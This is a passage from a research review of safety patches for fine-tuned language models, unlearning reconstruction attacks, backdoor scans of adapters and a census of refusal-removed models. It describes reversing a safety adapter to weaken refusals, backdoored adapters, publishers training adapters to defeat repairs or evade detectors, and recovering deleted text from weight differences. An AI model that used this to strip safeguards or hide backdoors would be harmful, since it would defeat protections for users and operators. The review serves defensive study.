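SafetyLock also takes its directions from the original instruct model and reuses them on fine-tunes. It selects the attention heads whose signals best separate safe replies from unsafe ones, calculates a direction for each head, and adds a fixed push along that direction. The operator can add the push while the model runs or build it into the model once. Finding the directions took between 2 and 10 minutes, and applying them to a fine-tune took less than a hundredth of a second.

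In their own tests, Zhu and colleagues got strong results on much larger models. After fine-tuning on openly harmful examples, SafetyLock lowered the attack success rate of Llama 3 8B from 49.2% to 0.2%, and that of a 123-billion-weight Mistral model from 80.8% to 16.9%. The patched model still gave normal answers to 98.1% of 500 ordinary requests, compared with 99.4% before. The results look quite different in Han and Takahashi's test:

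| Llama 3.2 1B | Safety | Cyber | Harmless accepted | General | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official instruct model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Fine-tunes, unpatched | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With SafetyLock | 56.6 | 60.7 | 16.2 | 1.1 | 33.6 |
| With RESTA | 56.7 | 58.4 | 31.6 | 6.8 | 38.4 |
| With Safety Direction Adapter | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |

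SafetyLock raised safety by 5.8 points, but it nearly halved the share of harmless requests accepted and lowered the mean by 2.4. RESTA raised safety by 5.9 points and the mean by 2.3, the same overall gain as the new adapter. It also made the models accept slightly more harmless requests.

SafetyLock may have done so much worse here than in its own paper for several reasons. Zhu and colleagues checked ordinary requests, which would reveal little over-refusal, while Han and Takahashi used many that sound dangerous. Han and Takahashi also tested much smaller models and used one fixed strength without adjusting it for them. The fixed push may itself be a problem. In the example with two numbers, a fixed push of 1 would move the harmless request from 0.6 to 1.6, while the adapter moved it only to 0.8.

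The comparison also gives the Safety Direction Adapter an advantage. Han and Takahashi calculated its direction from about 60% of the prompts in each benchmark and scored all the patches on the rest, so the adapter was tested on new prompts from the same collections used to build it. RESTA and SafetyLock relied on their own authors' data. Given that advantage, the adapter's 2.6-point safety lead over RESTA is small.

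The differences between these patches may be clearer on models that fine-tuning has heavily damaged. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, trained a low-rank patch to handle such damage. They fine-tuned a model slightly on harmful and ordinary examples, trained the patch to restore its refusals while preserving ordinary answers, then damaged the model a little more and repeated the process. They applied the finished patch to every fine-tune of the same model.

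On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, RESTA and EnchTable made 99% and 100% of replies safe after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. After fine-tuning on 500 or 1,000 examples from other datasets, 8% to 16% of replies were safe with either patch, about the same as with no patch. TRACE reached 100% each time. It kept accuracy on three tasks within 1.7 points of the unpatched fine-tunes, but those tasks do not measure over-refusal. Because RESTA failed after the larger fine-tunes, its good result in the 1B test does not mean that it can repair a deliberately damaged model, and the same caution applies to the Safety Direction Adapter.

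### Judges that disagree

The scores are hard to trust. Three language models judged each reply by choosing between two labels, such as refusal and compliance, and Han and Takahashi counted the majority verdict. All three judges agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 replies, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen at random.

Judges can fall below that level and still be of some use, for example if one is consistently strict and another consistently lenient. Han and Takahashi regard the disagreement as a sign of how difficult the items were. That seems too generous, because the choice of judge can reverse the result. On Llama 3.2 1B, the majority verdict gives a safety gain of 8.5 points. The largest judge alone gives a gain of 12.1, and each of the other two gives a loss of 0.1. On Qwen3 1.7B, the majority gives a gain of 3.5, while the individual judges give −3.0, +2.0 and −22.0. (The single-judge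 figures leave out three of the 12 small models.)

Some of the judges' verdicts are odd. One 27B model answered a harmful request with a string of exclamation marks and other symbols, and the judges recorded a successful attack. In another case, a model gave a date for the first appearance of Pikachu, a cartoon character, and the judges recorded a refusal. An additional AI judge agreed with the majority on 79% of a sample from one set of harmful requests but only 53% of a sample about cyberattacks. No person labelled a sample for comparison.

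The low absolute scores add to these doubts. The official Llama 3.2 1B model was judged to have wrongly refused almost 73% of harmless requests, perhaps partly because every model was instructed to refuse anything unsafe, which is not how all of them would normally run. The same model scored 16.9 on the two general tests, although guessing would score about 25% on one of them, MMLU. These scores therefore provide almost no evidence that the adapter left general ability unchanged at 1B, and Han and Takahashi rely more on the larger models for this claim.

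The paper describes the sizes of the gains as "directional", meaning that the sign is more reliable than the number. For safety, even the sign is uncertain when different judges give different signs. The results support the claim that the adapter changes how often models refuse, but they are too noisy to rank it against RESTA.

Han and Takahashi used only fixed test prompts, not adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps rewriting a request until the patched model complies. Zhu and colleagues tried four adaptive attacks on a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and SafetyLock lowered the attacks' success rates from 70–98% to 2–14%. The lack of such tests for the newer adapter is an important gap because at least a few of a clinic's users will probably rephrase a refused request.

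### The reversed adapter and staged disclosure

Han and Takahashi warn that someone could reverse the adapter's sign and use it to weaken refusals. In the example with two numbers, the reversed adapter would lower the harmful request's signal from 3 to 2. They report no test of how well this works, but they note that most earlier research on refusal directions aimed to weaken refusals, with strong results. They also warn against stacking several patches without permission.

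For these reasons they want to treat the adapters as controlled files. If a venue accepts their paper, they plan to publish the software that evaluates models and makes the adapters. They would release the adapters in stages, after a review for possible misuse.

Withholding the adapters probably achieves little. The instruct models are public, and Han and Takahashi calculated the direction for the small ones in one to two minutes on a single older data-centre graphics card. Anyone with their software could do the same, and a competent programmer could recreate the method from the paper without it.

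The Safety Direction Adapter requires no training, so anyone with enough hardware to run a model, however large, can also calculate its safety direction. Publishing the adapter would therefore save a hostile user some effort but little computation, whereas a published RESTA vector can save them a training run.

The best argument for withholding the adapters is that some people could reverse the sign of a ready-made file but could not calculate a direction themselves. But those people can already download models without refusals, and withholding also hurts clinics and other small operators that lack the same skills and would benefit most from a finished patch. Staged release makes more sense for a brand-new model, but even then, releasing the software while holding back the adapters seems inconsistent.

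Secrecy works better for a company that never gives its customers the weights. Li and colleagues designed TRACE for services that fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then run it for the customer. The company adds the patch and keeps the patch and the weights to itself, so customers can't reverse or subtract the patch.

### Patches that leave the weights alone

Another kind of patch leaves the weights unchanged. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) trained a short prefix that the operator's software puts in front of every prompt. The prefix consists of 50 lists of numbers in the form that the model uses internally for words. Training can set these numbers to values that match no actual word, so the prefix is not readable text.

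The researchers collected answers from a safer model and trained the prefix until the original model imitated them. They then trained the prefix further to steer the model toward the safer model's answers and away from its original ones. The safer model can come from another family, and the method requires only its answers, not its weights. In one test, a Llama 2 prefix trained on answers from another family's model reduced toxic text more than one trained on answers from a safer version of Llama 2.

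The prefix for Llama 2 7B has about 0.2 million numbers, roughly 200 times fewer than the rank-16 LoRA adapter that Arif and colleagues compared it with. It reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for the LoRA adapter. The factor of 200 slightly overstates the prefix's size advantage, because a rank-one LoRA adapter, the same rank as the Safety Direction Adapter, matched the 69% with only about 12 times as many numbers as the prefix. The prefix slowed the model by 2.5%, while the LoRA adapters slowed it by more than 20%, but an operator can avoid the LoRA delay by folding the adapter into the weights.

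General knowledge barely changed on the two Llama models. On Aya-23, a multilingual model, the prefix almost eliminated toxic output but lowered the MMLU score from 49.4% to 44.0%.

Arif and colleagues fine-tuned three models so that they complied with 68–70% of harmful requests, and the prefix lowered this to zero on all three. It also lowered the success rate of three kinds of jailbreak from 100% to zero, although one attack had only five attempts per request and another was simplified. These results look almost too good, since a model that refused everything would get the same scores and the paper reports no over-refusal test for these prefixes. Perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for another language model to predict, rose from about 2 to 9. It matched the safer model's perplexity to four decimal places in all three cases, which is surprising unless both models gave the same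 stock refusals.

A prefix file is 4.71 MB, compared with about 13 GB for the whole model, so a company can send out a fix without asking customers to download the model again. Training one took less than two hours. However, each prefix in these tests was for one model, and Arif and colleagues did not test whether it also works on that model's fine-tunes.

Unlike software patches, these fixes can undo one another when combined. Averaging a prefix against toxicity with one against gender bias left toxic output as common as with no patch. A single prefix trained on toxicity, then bias, then harmful requests worked for the last of these, but the share of prompts that produced toxic text rose from 43% after the first stage to 85%. A company that used prefixes for regular updates would have to retest every earlier fix.

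A prefix is also easy to remove. An operator can drop a faulty one immediately and get back exactly the original model without subtracting a weight update, but a hostile holder of the weights can leave it out just as easily. A developer can merge the Safety Direction Adapter into a checkpoint before release, so that people who download the model get the patch by default. A prefix leaves the weights unpatched, so every operator has to remember to load it.

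Prefixes may be safer to publish than the adapter. Reversing the adapter's sign turns an increase along a direction into a decrease, but reversing the numbers in a prefix gives the model a different and probably meaningless input. There is no particular reason to expect that input to weaken refusals. Someone could still train a harmful prefix from scratch, but the published safety prefix would probably not help them much.

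## Recovering what was removed by comparing two versions of a model

A developer can also publish an update to delete something from a model, such as a person's private details or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Comparing the old and new weights can help someone work out what the developer deleted, which makes this kind of update the closest AI counterpart to a software patch that attackers learn from.

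### Why a deletion leaves traces

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Developers may want this for privacy, copyright or safety. The most reliable way is to retrain the model without the data, which is called exact unlearning. This is usually too expensive for a large language model, so developers use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights. One common method runs training in reverse, adjusting the weights to make a text less likely instead of more likely.

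The weights that mattered most for the deleted data tend to change the most. *WARP* (Maheri, Cadet and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why approximate unlearning is especially revealing. Developers keep the changes small to protect the model's other abilities, so the difference between the two versions reflects little besides the deletion. Removing data that strongly influences the original model's weights also changes those weights more.

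A very small model shows how much two versions can reveal. Suppose a company predicts salaries from education by fitting a straight line to four employees. Their years of education, relative to the average, are +3, +1, −2 and −2, and their salaries are 48, 32, 26 and 26 thousand. The best line is

salary = 33 + 4 × years.

The first employee asks the company to delete their data. The company fits the line again to the other three and gets

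salary = 30 + 2 × years.

Someone who has both formulas sees that the constant fell by 3 and the slope by 2. For a linear model of this type, the change follows a simple rule:

C × (old weights − new weights) = error × deleted record

Here C describes how the inputs vary across the original data, and the error is how far the new model's prediction falls short of the deleted person's salary. C multiplies the change in the slope by 18 (the sum of the squared years, 9 + 1 + 4 + 4) and the change in the constant by 4 (the number of employees), which gives 18 × 2 = 36 and 4 × 3 = 12. Every record has a 1 for the constant, so the error is 12 and the deleted person has 36 ÷ 12 = 3 extra years of education. The new formula predicts a salary of 36 for that person, so the actual salary was 36 + 12 = 48.

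Although the company deleted the record perfectly, the two formulas still reveal all of it. An outsider would not know the 18 but could estimate it from public data about similar people.

### Simple models and images

Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, based an attack on this rule. Their attacker has the model's weights from before and after one record was deleted, plus public data of the same kind, but none of the training data. The developer fully retrains the model after each deletion, so the attack does not depend on careless deletion. Linear models normally reveal little about individuals. On a task about people's incomes, a standard attack for identifying who was in the training data did barely better than guessing.

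The researchers extended the method to models that transform the input in a fixed way before a linear layer and, with an approximation, to other types. They tested it on small images of digits, clothes and everyday objects, and measured the cosine similarity between each deleted image and its reconstruction. In every setting, the attack beat both guessing the average public image and guessing the public image whose prediction had changed most. The models were tiny, one with about 40,000 weights, and each deletion removed a single image, so the result is only weak evidence about language models.

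*Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 published attacks and defences under common conditions. In its reconstruction tests, the attacker tried to recover chest X-rays, faces or small photographs after the developer had retrained an image model without them. Similarity to the deleted images was between 0.50 and 0.66 when the attacker had only the original model, and between 0.77 and 0.97 with both versions. The attack that reached 0.97 used the models' output probabilities and an additional dataset, but not the weights. Keeping the weights secret is therefore not enough to protect the deleted images if people can still query both versions.

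A related attack only tries to determine whether an image was deleted. On the small photographs, an attacker with the original model alone was right about half the time, no better than chance. With both versions, the best attack was right 94% of the time, using only the label each model assigned. Deletion can also expose people who never asked for it. After the researchers removed a random tenth of the training images, many of the remaining ones became easier to identify as training data.

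Despite the benchmark's title, its main reconstruction results are for image models.

### Reconstructing deleted text with TRACE

*TRACE: Data-Free Text Reconstruction Attacks against Approximate Unlearning in LLMs* (October 2026) does the same for language models. (It is unrelated to Li and colleagues' safety patch, also called TRACE.) The attacker has the weights of both versions and knows nothing about the deleted text.

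A language model stores a row of numbers for each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. In most models, unlearning changes only the rows for words in the deleted text, so the TRACE attack can get a short list of candidate words by comparing the two versions. It then assembles sentences from this list, favouring those to which the old version assigns a much higher probability than the new one does.

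The researchers fine-tuned six models with 1.1 to 13 billion weights on invented author profiles or news sentences, then deleted eight items at a time with six unlearning methods. They counted an item as exactly recovered if all its words appeared in a reconstruction in the right order. Depending on the model, the data and the method, TRACE recovered 61% to 96% of the items. One recovered item was the news sentence "It feels like a process which has now passed its best before date." A version of TRACE that ranked sentences only by the probability the old model assigned them recovered 0% to 48%, so most of the success came from comparing the two versions of the model.

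The largest model was among the most vulnerable, with at least 92% of the deleted text recovered in every test. Deleting more text at once reduced recovery only a little. TRACE still recovered 71% to 74% of 128 items deleted together from Llama 2 7B.

These rates depend heavily on how well the model had memorised the text. In the main experiments, each model made five passes over its fine-tuning data. The table shows how the share of news sentences recovered from the smallest model changed with the number of passes.

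| Passes through the text | With both sets of weights | With output probabilities only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 51% | 28% |
| 5 | 76% | 55% |
| 6 | 84% | 58% |

A model memorizes a sentence much less strongly when it appears only once in an enormous pretraining dataset, so TRACE would probably recover far less ordinary pretraining data. TRACE also recovered less after exact retraining than after approximate unlearning (5% versus 51% of the sentences, with four passes).

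The experiments are less informative about dangerous knowledge. One test used long passages from WMDP, a benchmark for knowledge related to weapons, but the passages came from its harmless biomedical text. TRACE reconstructed them better than an earlier attack that used the first ten words of each passage, but reconstructing a text is different from regaining the ability to answer questions about its subject.

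### Hiding the change

Compressing the new model does little to protect the deleted text. In the TRACE experiments, the attack still recovered 95% of the news sentences when the unlearned Llama 2 7B was stored at four bits per weight. Setting half the weights to zero made reconstruction much worse, but it also made the deleted sentences more likely again, which defeats the purpose of unlearning.

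Adding noise during unlearning has a similar drawback. Enough noise to roughly halve the overlap between the reconstructions and the deleted text also made the smallest model forget less. Further fine-tuning on other data before release made the attack harder but did not stop it. Some older privacy methods mix many examples together during training, but *UnlearnShield* (2026) points out that this does not work when a developer has to delete a single item.

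Maheri and colleagues' defence, WARP, relies on the fact that different weights can produce the same behaviour. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input by 2 and then by 6, or by 12 overall. Unlearning lowers the 6 to 5, so the overall factor becomes 10. If the developer publishes the weights 4 and 2.5 instead of 2 and 5, the factor is still 10, but someone comparing the versions sees changes of +2 and −3.5 instead of 0 and −1.

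An attacker could easily undo a rescaling this simple, much as re-basin methods undo a reordering of units. WARP's more elaborate main version moves the weights during unlearning in directions that hardly affect the model's performance on the data the developer wants to keep. It chooses moves that take the model further from the original and weaken the deleted data's influence on the weights.

Maheri and colleagues tested WARP with six unlearning methods on image models. They measured how well an attacker could distinguish deleted images from images the model had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For attackers who saw only the model's outputs, WARP removed between 4% and 64% of the advantage over guessing. For attackers with both sets of weights, the paper reports a best reduction of 92%, but the scores in its table, which fall from 0.659 to 0.533, give a reduction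 of 79%. The protection was much weaker for some other unlearning methods, and in the worst case the score fell only from 0.938 to 0.907.

In a separate reconstruction test with one unlearning method, WARP roughly doubled the error in the recovered images. It lowered accuracy by at most about one percentage point and increased the running time of unlearning by 27% on average. Adding enough noise to protect deleted images about as well as WARP did left the model with 68% accuracy, compared with 80% with WARP.

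WARP has not been tested in the same way on language models, which Maheri and colleagues leave to future work. Qian and colleagues found that the defences in their benchmark had limited effect, so developers should not yet count on publishing a deletion safely.

### Auditing a fine-tune by its delta

The same comparison can help an honest operator look for backdoors. A clinic that downloads a fine-tune often has only the publisher's description of it, and the publisher may have hidden a backdoor that makes the model misbehave when it sees a secret word or phrase. Ordinary tests will miss it unless a tester happens to type that trigger.

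Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, find the strongest directions in the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and its base model's, which they expect to correspond to newly learned behaviour. While the model runs, their software records how strongly each conversation activates those directions and flags conversations whose values fall outside the range seen so far. They tested it on nine kinds of backdoored model that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The software flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered conversations in eight cases and 67% in the ninth, where the trigger words were also common in ordinary conversations. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of normal conversations.

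They also ran a million conversations through three official instruct models and asked a language model to describe what the most extreme conversations along each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions seemed to concern emoji, compared with one or two for the OLMo and Llama models. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's training data is public, and about one example in a thousand contained such material.

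The method can miss things, though. Political content made up 2% to 4% of the OLMo examples checked, but none of the directions seemed to be about politics. More seriously for security, the audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations the auditor supplies, so it will miss a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tries to identify a fine-tune's purpose without supplying relevant conversations, by comparing the internal signals of two versions instead of their weights. The researchers studied 33 models that had each learned something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes. They fed random web text to each model and its original, then translated the average difference in signals over the first five tokens into words. The words for one cake model included "culinary". An AI auditor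 with such clues was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed the traces, and a malicious publisher could easily do the same.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own training. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes, each with a hidden topic that appeared only after a secret code, and used all but 100 to train the adapter. On the other 100, the adapter's descriptions scored 4.76 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 1.38 for asking each model 20 ordinary questions. The adapter also worked with kinds of trigger that were not in its training data. But an adapter trained to report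 hidden topics failed to summarise news that a model had learned, so it can't be expected to detect every kind of tampering.

Checking the hundreds of thousands of adapters on a hub requires a method that takes less computation. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers that describe the size and shape of its changes to one layer. They trained a simple classifier for each of three small model families, using 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. Each classifier correctly labelled all 100 new adapters from its family. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly on one small Qwen model, using simple measures of the size of the changes.

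These perfect scores probably overstate how well such a scan would work on a real hub. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same two triggers in training and testing, and assumed that attackers do not try to evade the detector. An attacker who can run the detector can keep adjusting a backdoored adapter until it passes. A scan could still be an easy way to catch careless attackers, and the clinic would then test the adapters that pass.

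### Deleting dangerous knowledge from a public model

If a lab finds that an open-weight model it has already released contains too much knowledge about making a weapon, it can use unlearning to remove that knowledge and publish a new version. Like any safety patch, this mainly helps honest operators. A hostile holder can keep the old version and doesn't need TRACE to recover what was removed.

Publishing the deletion may also reveal which topics were deleted. Zhong and Raghunathan tested their method on three models with deleted topics, and it flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of the conversations about those topics. Someone could use the same comparison to learn which subjects a lab considers too dangerous, then ask the old model about them. This adds little for well-known weapons, but it could matter if the lab has deleted something obscure whose danger few people had noticed.

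Zhong and Raghunathan partly restored deleted knowledge in one model using the weight difference, but the new version may also be unsafe by itself. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that some of the knowledge deleted from Llama 3.1 8B came back after modest retraining. Several of the checkpoints that seemed to resist this had simply lost much of their general ability. Withdrawing the old version, even if that were possible, would not solve the problem. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified deleted topics by querying only the new model, with the help of the data it was meant to remember.

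Removing private data requires more caution than removing dangerous knowledge. A person's address may be one line among billions that the old model has seen, and nobody would know to search for it. An update that deletes only that line could draw attention to it and help an attacker reconstruct it. The lab should avoid publishing such an update separately. It would do better to leave the data out of the next model it trains from scratch, which also avoids most of the weaknesses of approximate unlearning.

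If the lab cannot wait that long, it can combine the deletion with a large amount of other training, then try to reconstruct the deleted data before release. It has both versions and knows exactly what it deleted, so it can measure how much an attacker would recover. If the lab has never released the old weights, keeping them private and no longer offering the old version to users is a much better option.

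## Adapters and checkpoints without refusals on public model hubs

Models that no longer refuse harmful requests are easy to find on public hubs, and most of the files are copies of other such models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count, a census of models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026.

### The census

The researchers searched the hub for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for such models. This gave them 17,727 candidates. A language model, GPT-5, sorted the candidates and rejected about 30% of them as false matches, which left 12,360:

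| Kind | Number |
|---|---|
| Original safety-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

An original is a model whose safeguards the uploader removed on purpose. A compressed copy is a quantized version of such a model that runs on an ordinary computer. The census counts pages on the hub, so it can count the same weights more than once.

There are clearly thousands of these models, but the totals are rough. No person checked GPT-5's decisions, and the census leaves out other hubs and files that people share privately. The count also depends on the search terms. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure of more than 6,500 for July 2026, based on uploaders' tags. A labelled model may not always comply, either. 10a Labs cites an earlier study by Sokhansanj (2025), in which models of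 this kind complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to one of these models. They classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on safeguards being absent, and the rest as ambiguous. Of all the applications, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were for document processing.

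The harm this represents is hard to estimate. The applications had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to bookmarks) in total, or roughly seven each, so most are probably obscure. But criminals have no reason to publish their software, and the census doesn't cover what people build in private.

### Why deleting a model does not recall it

A compressed copy is a complete model. It loads nothing from the page of the original, so it keeps working if that page disappears.

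At least 1,055 accounts published originals and at least 1,011 published copies, but only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published copies. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, and those copies would stay online if the producer deleted the originals. Some copies are also on a second public registry that Hugging Face does not control, and nobody knows how many are on private disks.

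Copying is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies, and one of them published 36%. 10a Labs concludes that changes at a few copying accounts would affect availability more than the same action against producers. This is plausible, but the effect might not last. One of the three accounts, with 936 copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face since the census. 10a Labs says that copies of its files persist elsewhere but does not count them. Even if all those copies had vanished, most of the originals would presumably remain, and compressing them again is easy to automate. Another of the three accounts has published more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary ones, so closing it would also hurt many honest users.

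Hugging Face does remove some models. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that it had taken down one marketed for cyberattacks, while many others remained.

Licences do little to stop people from publishing models without refusals. Some developers' licences forbid certain uses and require anyone who shares a derived model to pass on the terms. Laufer and colleagues compared about 320,000 derived models with their parents and found a different licence in 15% of cases. The new licence was usually less restrictive, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's licence. Checking for a developer's signature could show that a copy is not an official release, but people who want a model without refusals already know that.

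### Adapters or full checkpoints

10a Labs lists adapters among the ways to remove safeguards, but its census does not count them separately from full checkpoints. The compressed copies and merges, which make up 70% of the census, are almost certainly nearly all complete models, because the usual compressed formats are made for running complete models. The published data do not give the split for the 3,471 originals. Laufer and colleagues recorded whether each derived model was a fine-tune, an adapter, a quantized copy or a merge, but not whether it had lost its refusals. Someone could count the adapters fairly easily by checking file sizes, since an adapter's files are far smaller than a checkpoint's.

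An adapter is a delta that someone can try on other models straight away, while a full checkpoint first needs the official release subtracted from it. Anyone who knows how to use a delta can easily do this subtraction, so whether a model is shared as an adapter or a full checkpoint would make little difference to them. People without that skill are better served by a complete model that they can run immediately, and application builders seem to prefer this too. Of the 1,643 applications, 43% mention a registry that installs a compressed model with one command, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

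### Repairing adapters with NeWTral

Adapters that are unintentionally unsafe are a bigger problem for honest operators. Arazzi and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 69.8% when they added specialist adapters to base models, and 1.4% when the adapters' training had included safety examples. An operator who downloads a finished adapter usually has neither its training data nor a set of safety examples, and so cannot retrain it. Arazzi and colleagues therefore propose NeWTral (neural weight translation), which converts the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of a safer one.

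To build NeWTral, the researchers trained adapters for eight fields: medicine, biomedicine, chemistry, physics, maths, law, finance and academic subjects. They used ten datasets per field and trained two adapters on each, one on the specialist material alone and one with safety examples mixed in. They used eight of the ten pairs from each field to train NeWTral to predict what an unsafe adapter's weights would have been with safety training, and kept the other two for testing.

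NeWTral translates each of an adapter's thin matrices, A and B, separately, in three steps:

1. A cautious network proposes new values close to the old ones. It preserves the adapter's expertise but leaves many harmful answers in place.
2. An aggressive network proposes values much further away. It is usually better at stopping harmful answers but destroys a lot of the expertise.
3. A third network, the router, looks at simple statistics such as the average and spread of the values, and picks a number g between 0 and 1 that sets the mixture:

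new weights = (1 − g) × cautious proposal + g × aggressive proposal

Suppose an adapter weight is 0.40, the cautious network outputs a replacement value of 0.36, and the aggressive network outputs 0.10. If g is 0.25, the new weight is 0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.295.

The aggressive network replaces every adapter with nearly the same one, which refuses harmful requests but retains little knowledge of medicine or law. Unsafe adapters for different fields had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, and safely trained ones 0.09. After the aggressive network translated them, the similarity was 0.91. Using this network alone lowered accuracy on specialist questions by an average of 23 percentage points. The router limits this damage by giving the aggressive proposal more weight only where a matrix seems to need a large correction. On one model, its choices had a correlation of 0.85 with the correction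 actually needed.

The next table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three automatic judges. The last column gives the change in accuracy on specialist questions after the repair, in points.

| Base model | Specialist material only | After NeWTral | Trained with safety examples | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 7.4 | 0.3 | −8.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.4 | 10.4 | 0.4 | −6.9 |
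| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 16.6 | 7.1 | −0.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.3 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 68.9 | 7.5 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.3 | 20.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 63.6 | 22.9 | 1.4 | −8.1 |

The average rate of compliance with harmful requests fell from about 70% to 13%, but the repaired adapters still complied far more often than those with safety training, especially on the two largest models. They lost an average of 3.7 points in correct answers, compared with 2.8 for safety training. Both figures are uncertain because the test had only 160 questions. The harmless questions were ordinary specialist ones, so they would be a weak test of over-refusal.

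The hardest cases were adapters for fields where the expertise itself is dangerous. Chemistry adapters refused 40% of harmful requests with the cautious network alone and 77% with the full system. For medicine adapters, the rates were 76% and 96%.

NeWTral also works in fields it was not trained on. Leaving a whole field out of its training raised the attack success rate in that field by 0.7 to 6.7 points, as scored by one judge. It was weakened more by an automated attack that keeps rephrasing a request until the model complies, which succeeded about 34% of the time after the repair, down from 70%. The researchers recommend against using NeWTral as a substitute for filters on prompts and answers.

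### Fourteen downloaded adapters

Han and Takahashi object that earlier safety patches such as RESTA were tested on fine-tunes the researchers had made themselves, not on models from a public hub. The NeWTral results support this objection. Arazzi and colleagues downloaded 14 adapters made by other people and tried to repair them. Twelve improved, but the share of prompts that got a harmful and coherent answer fell only from 49.2% to 34.9%, a much smaller drop than in their own collection.

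The results varied widely between adapters. A published adapter made to give risky financial advice went from 63% harmful answers to 16%. The two adapters that did not improve got worse by 4 and 6 percentage points, and NeWTral had left many matrices in both untranslated. It handles only matrices of the shapes it learned from, so an adapter with a different rank must be converted first. Of 1,000 answers, the repair changed 207 from harmful to safe and 61 from safe to harmful.

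Five of the 14 were safety-removing adapters built for instruct models. The researchers added them to base models instead, because NeWTral had been trained to repair adapters for base models. The rate of harmful answers with one of these adapters fell from 80% to 42%. This is weak evidence about how such adapters behave in normal use, because a base model has few or no refusals to remove.

### Malicious adapters and a publisher who trains against the repair

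A malicious publisher can disguise a safety-removing adapter as something else, so an honest operator may install it unknowingly. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that merging in a malicious adapter can remove most of a model's refusals while hardly changing its task scores. A clinic that tests only whether its model answers medical questions correctly would therefore miss the loss of refusals.

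NeWTral might repair an adapter like this if its publisher has not planned for the repair. Arazzi and colleagues also tested a publisher who downloads NeWTral and adjusts a harmful adapter until NeWTral's output is close to the harmful original. An operator who then runs the repair in good faith gets the harmful behaviour back. The adapter answered 82.5% of harmful requests before any repair, 2.5% after an ordinary repair, and 85.0% after a repair that the publisher had prepared it for. In a smaller test on parts of several adapters, the preparation cancelled just under half of the correction to the weights, so a partial cancellation seems to be enough to undo the whole effect on behaviour.

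The preparation moves the weights mostly against the correction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.78, while real safety training moves them along with it (+0.53). This difference could reveal the preparation, but measuring it requires the adapter as it was beforehand, which the publisher has no reason to share. The researchers did not build a detector, and they treat this kind of publisher as outside what NeWTral can defend against.

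Scanners for backdoored adapters have the same weakness. A hub could avoid part of the problem by keeping the translator private and repairing adapters as people upload them. The publisher would then lack the translator's weights, which the tested attack needs. They could still upload many variants and study the repaired versions, so this would slow them down but probably not stop them. Operators who get their adapters elsewhere would also lose access to the repair.

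NeWTral is safer to publish than a patch made by subtraction, which can expose a damaged copy of the model. Undoing a NeWTral repair only restores the adapter that the operator originally downloaded.

### One correction or many

NeWTral produces a different correction for each adapter because the researchers found that no single correction would work for all of them. Using Qwen2.5 7B, they subtracted the unsafe adapter for each field from its safely trained counterpart. The differences for medicine and law were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028, which suggests that safety training changes the adapter differently in each field.

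This is in tension with patches like the Safety Direction Adapter, a single file for a whole model family. RESTA, EnchTable and SafeGene also reused one safety delta across many fine-tunes, often with good results.

Very different changes to weights can have the same effect. For example, if a model multiplies the weights 2 and 3, raising the first to 4 or the second to 6 doubles the output, but the two changes have a cosine similarity of zero. Arazzi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the repaired models. The corrections differed between fields, but the repair moved the model's internal signals along a single refusal direction, by 36.7 units for harmful requests and 6.1 for harmless ones.

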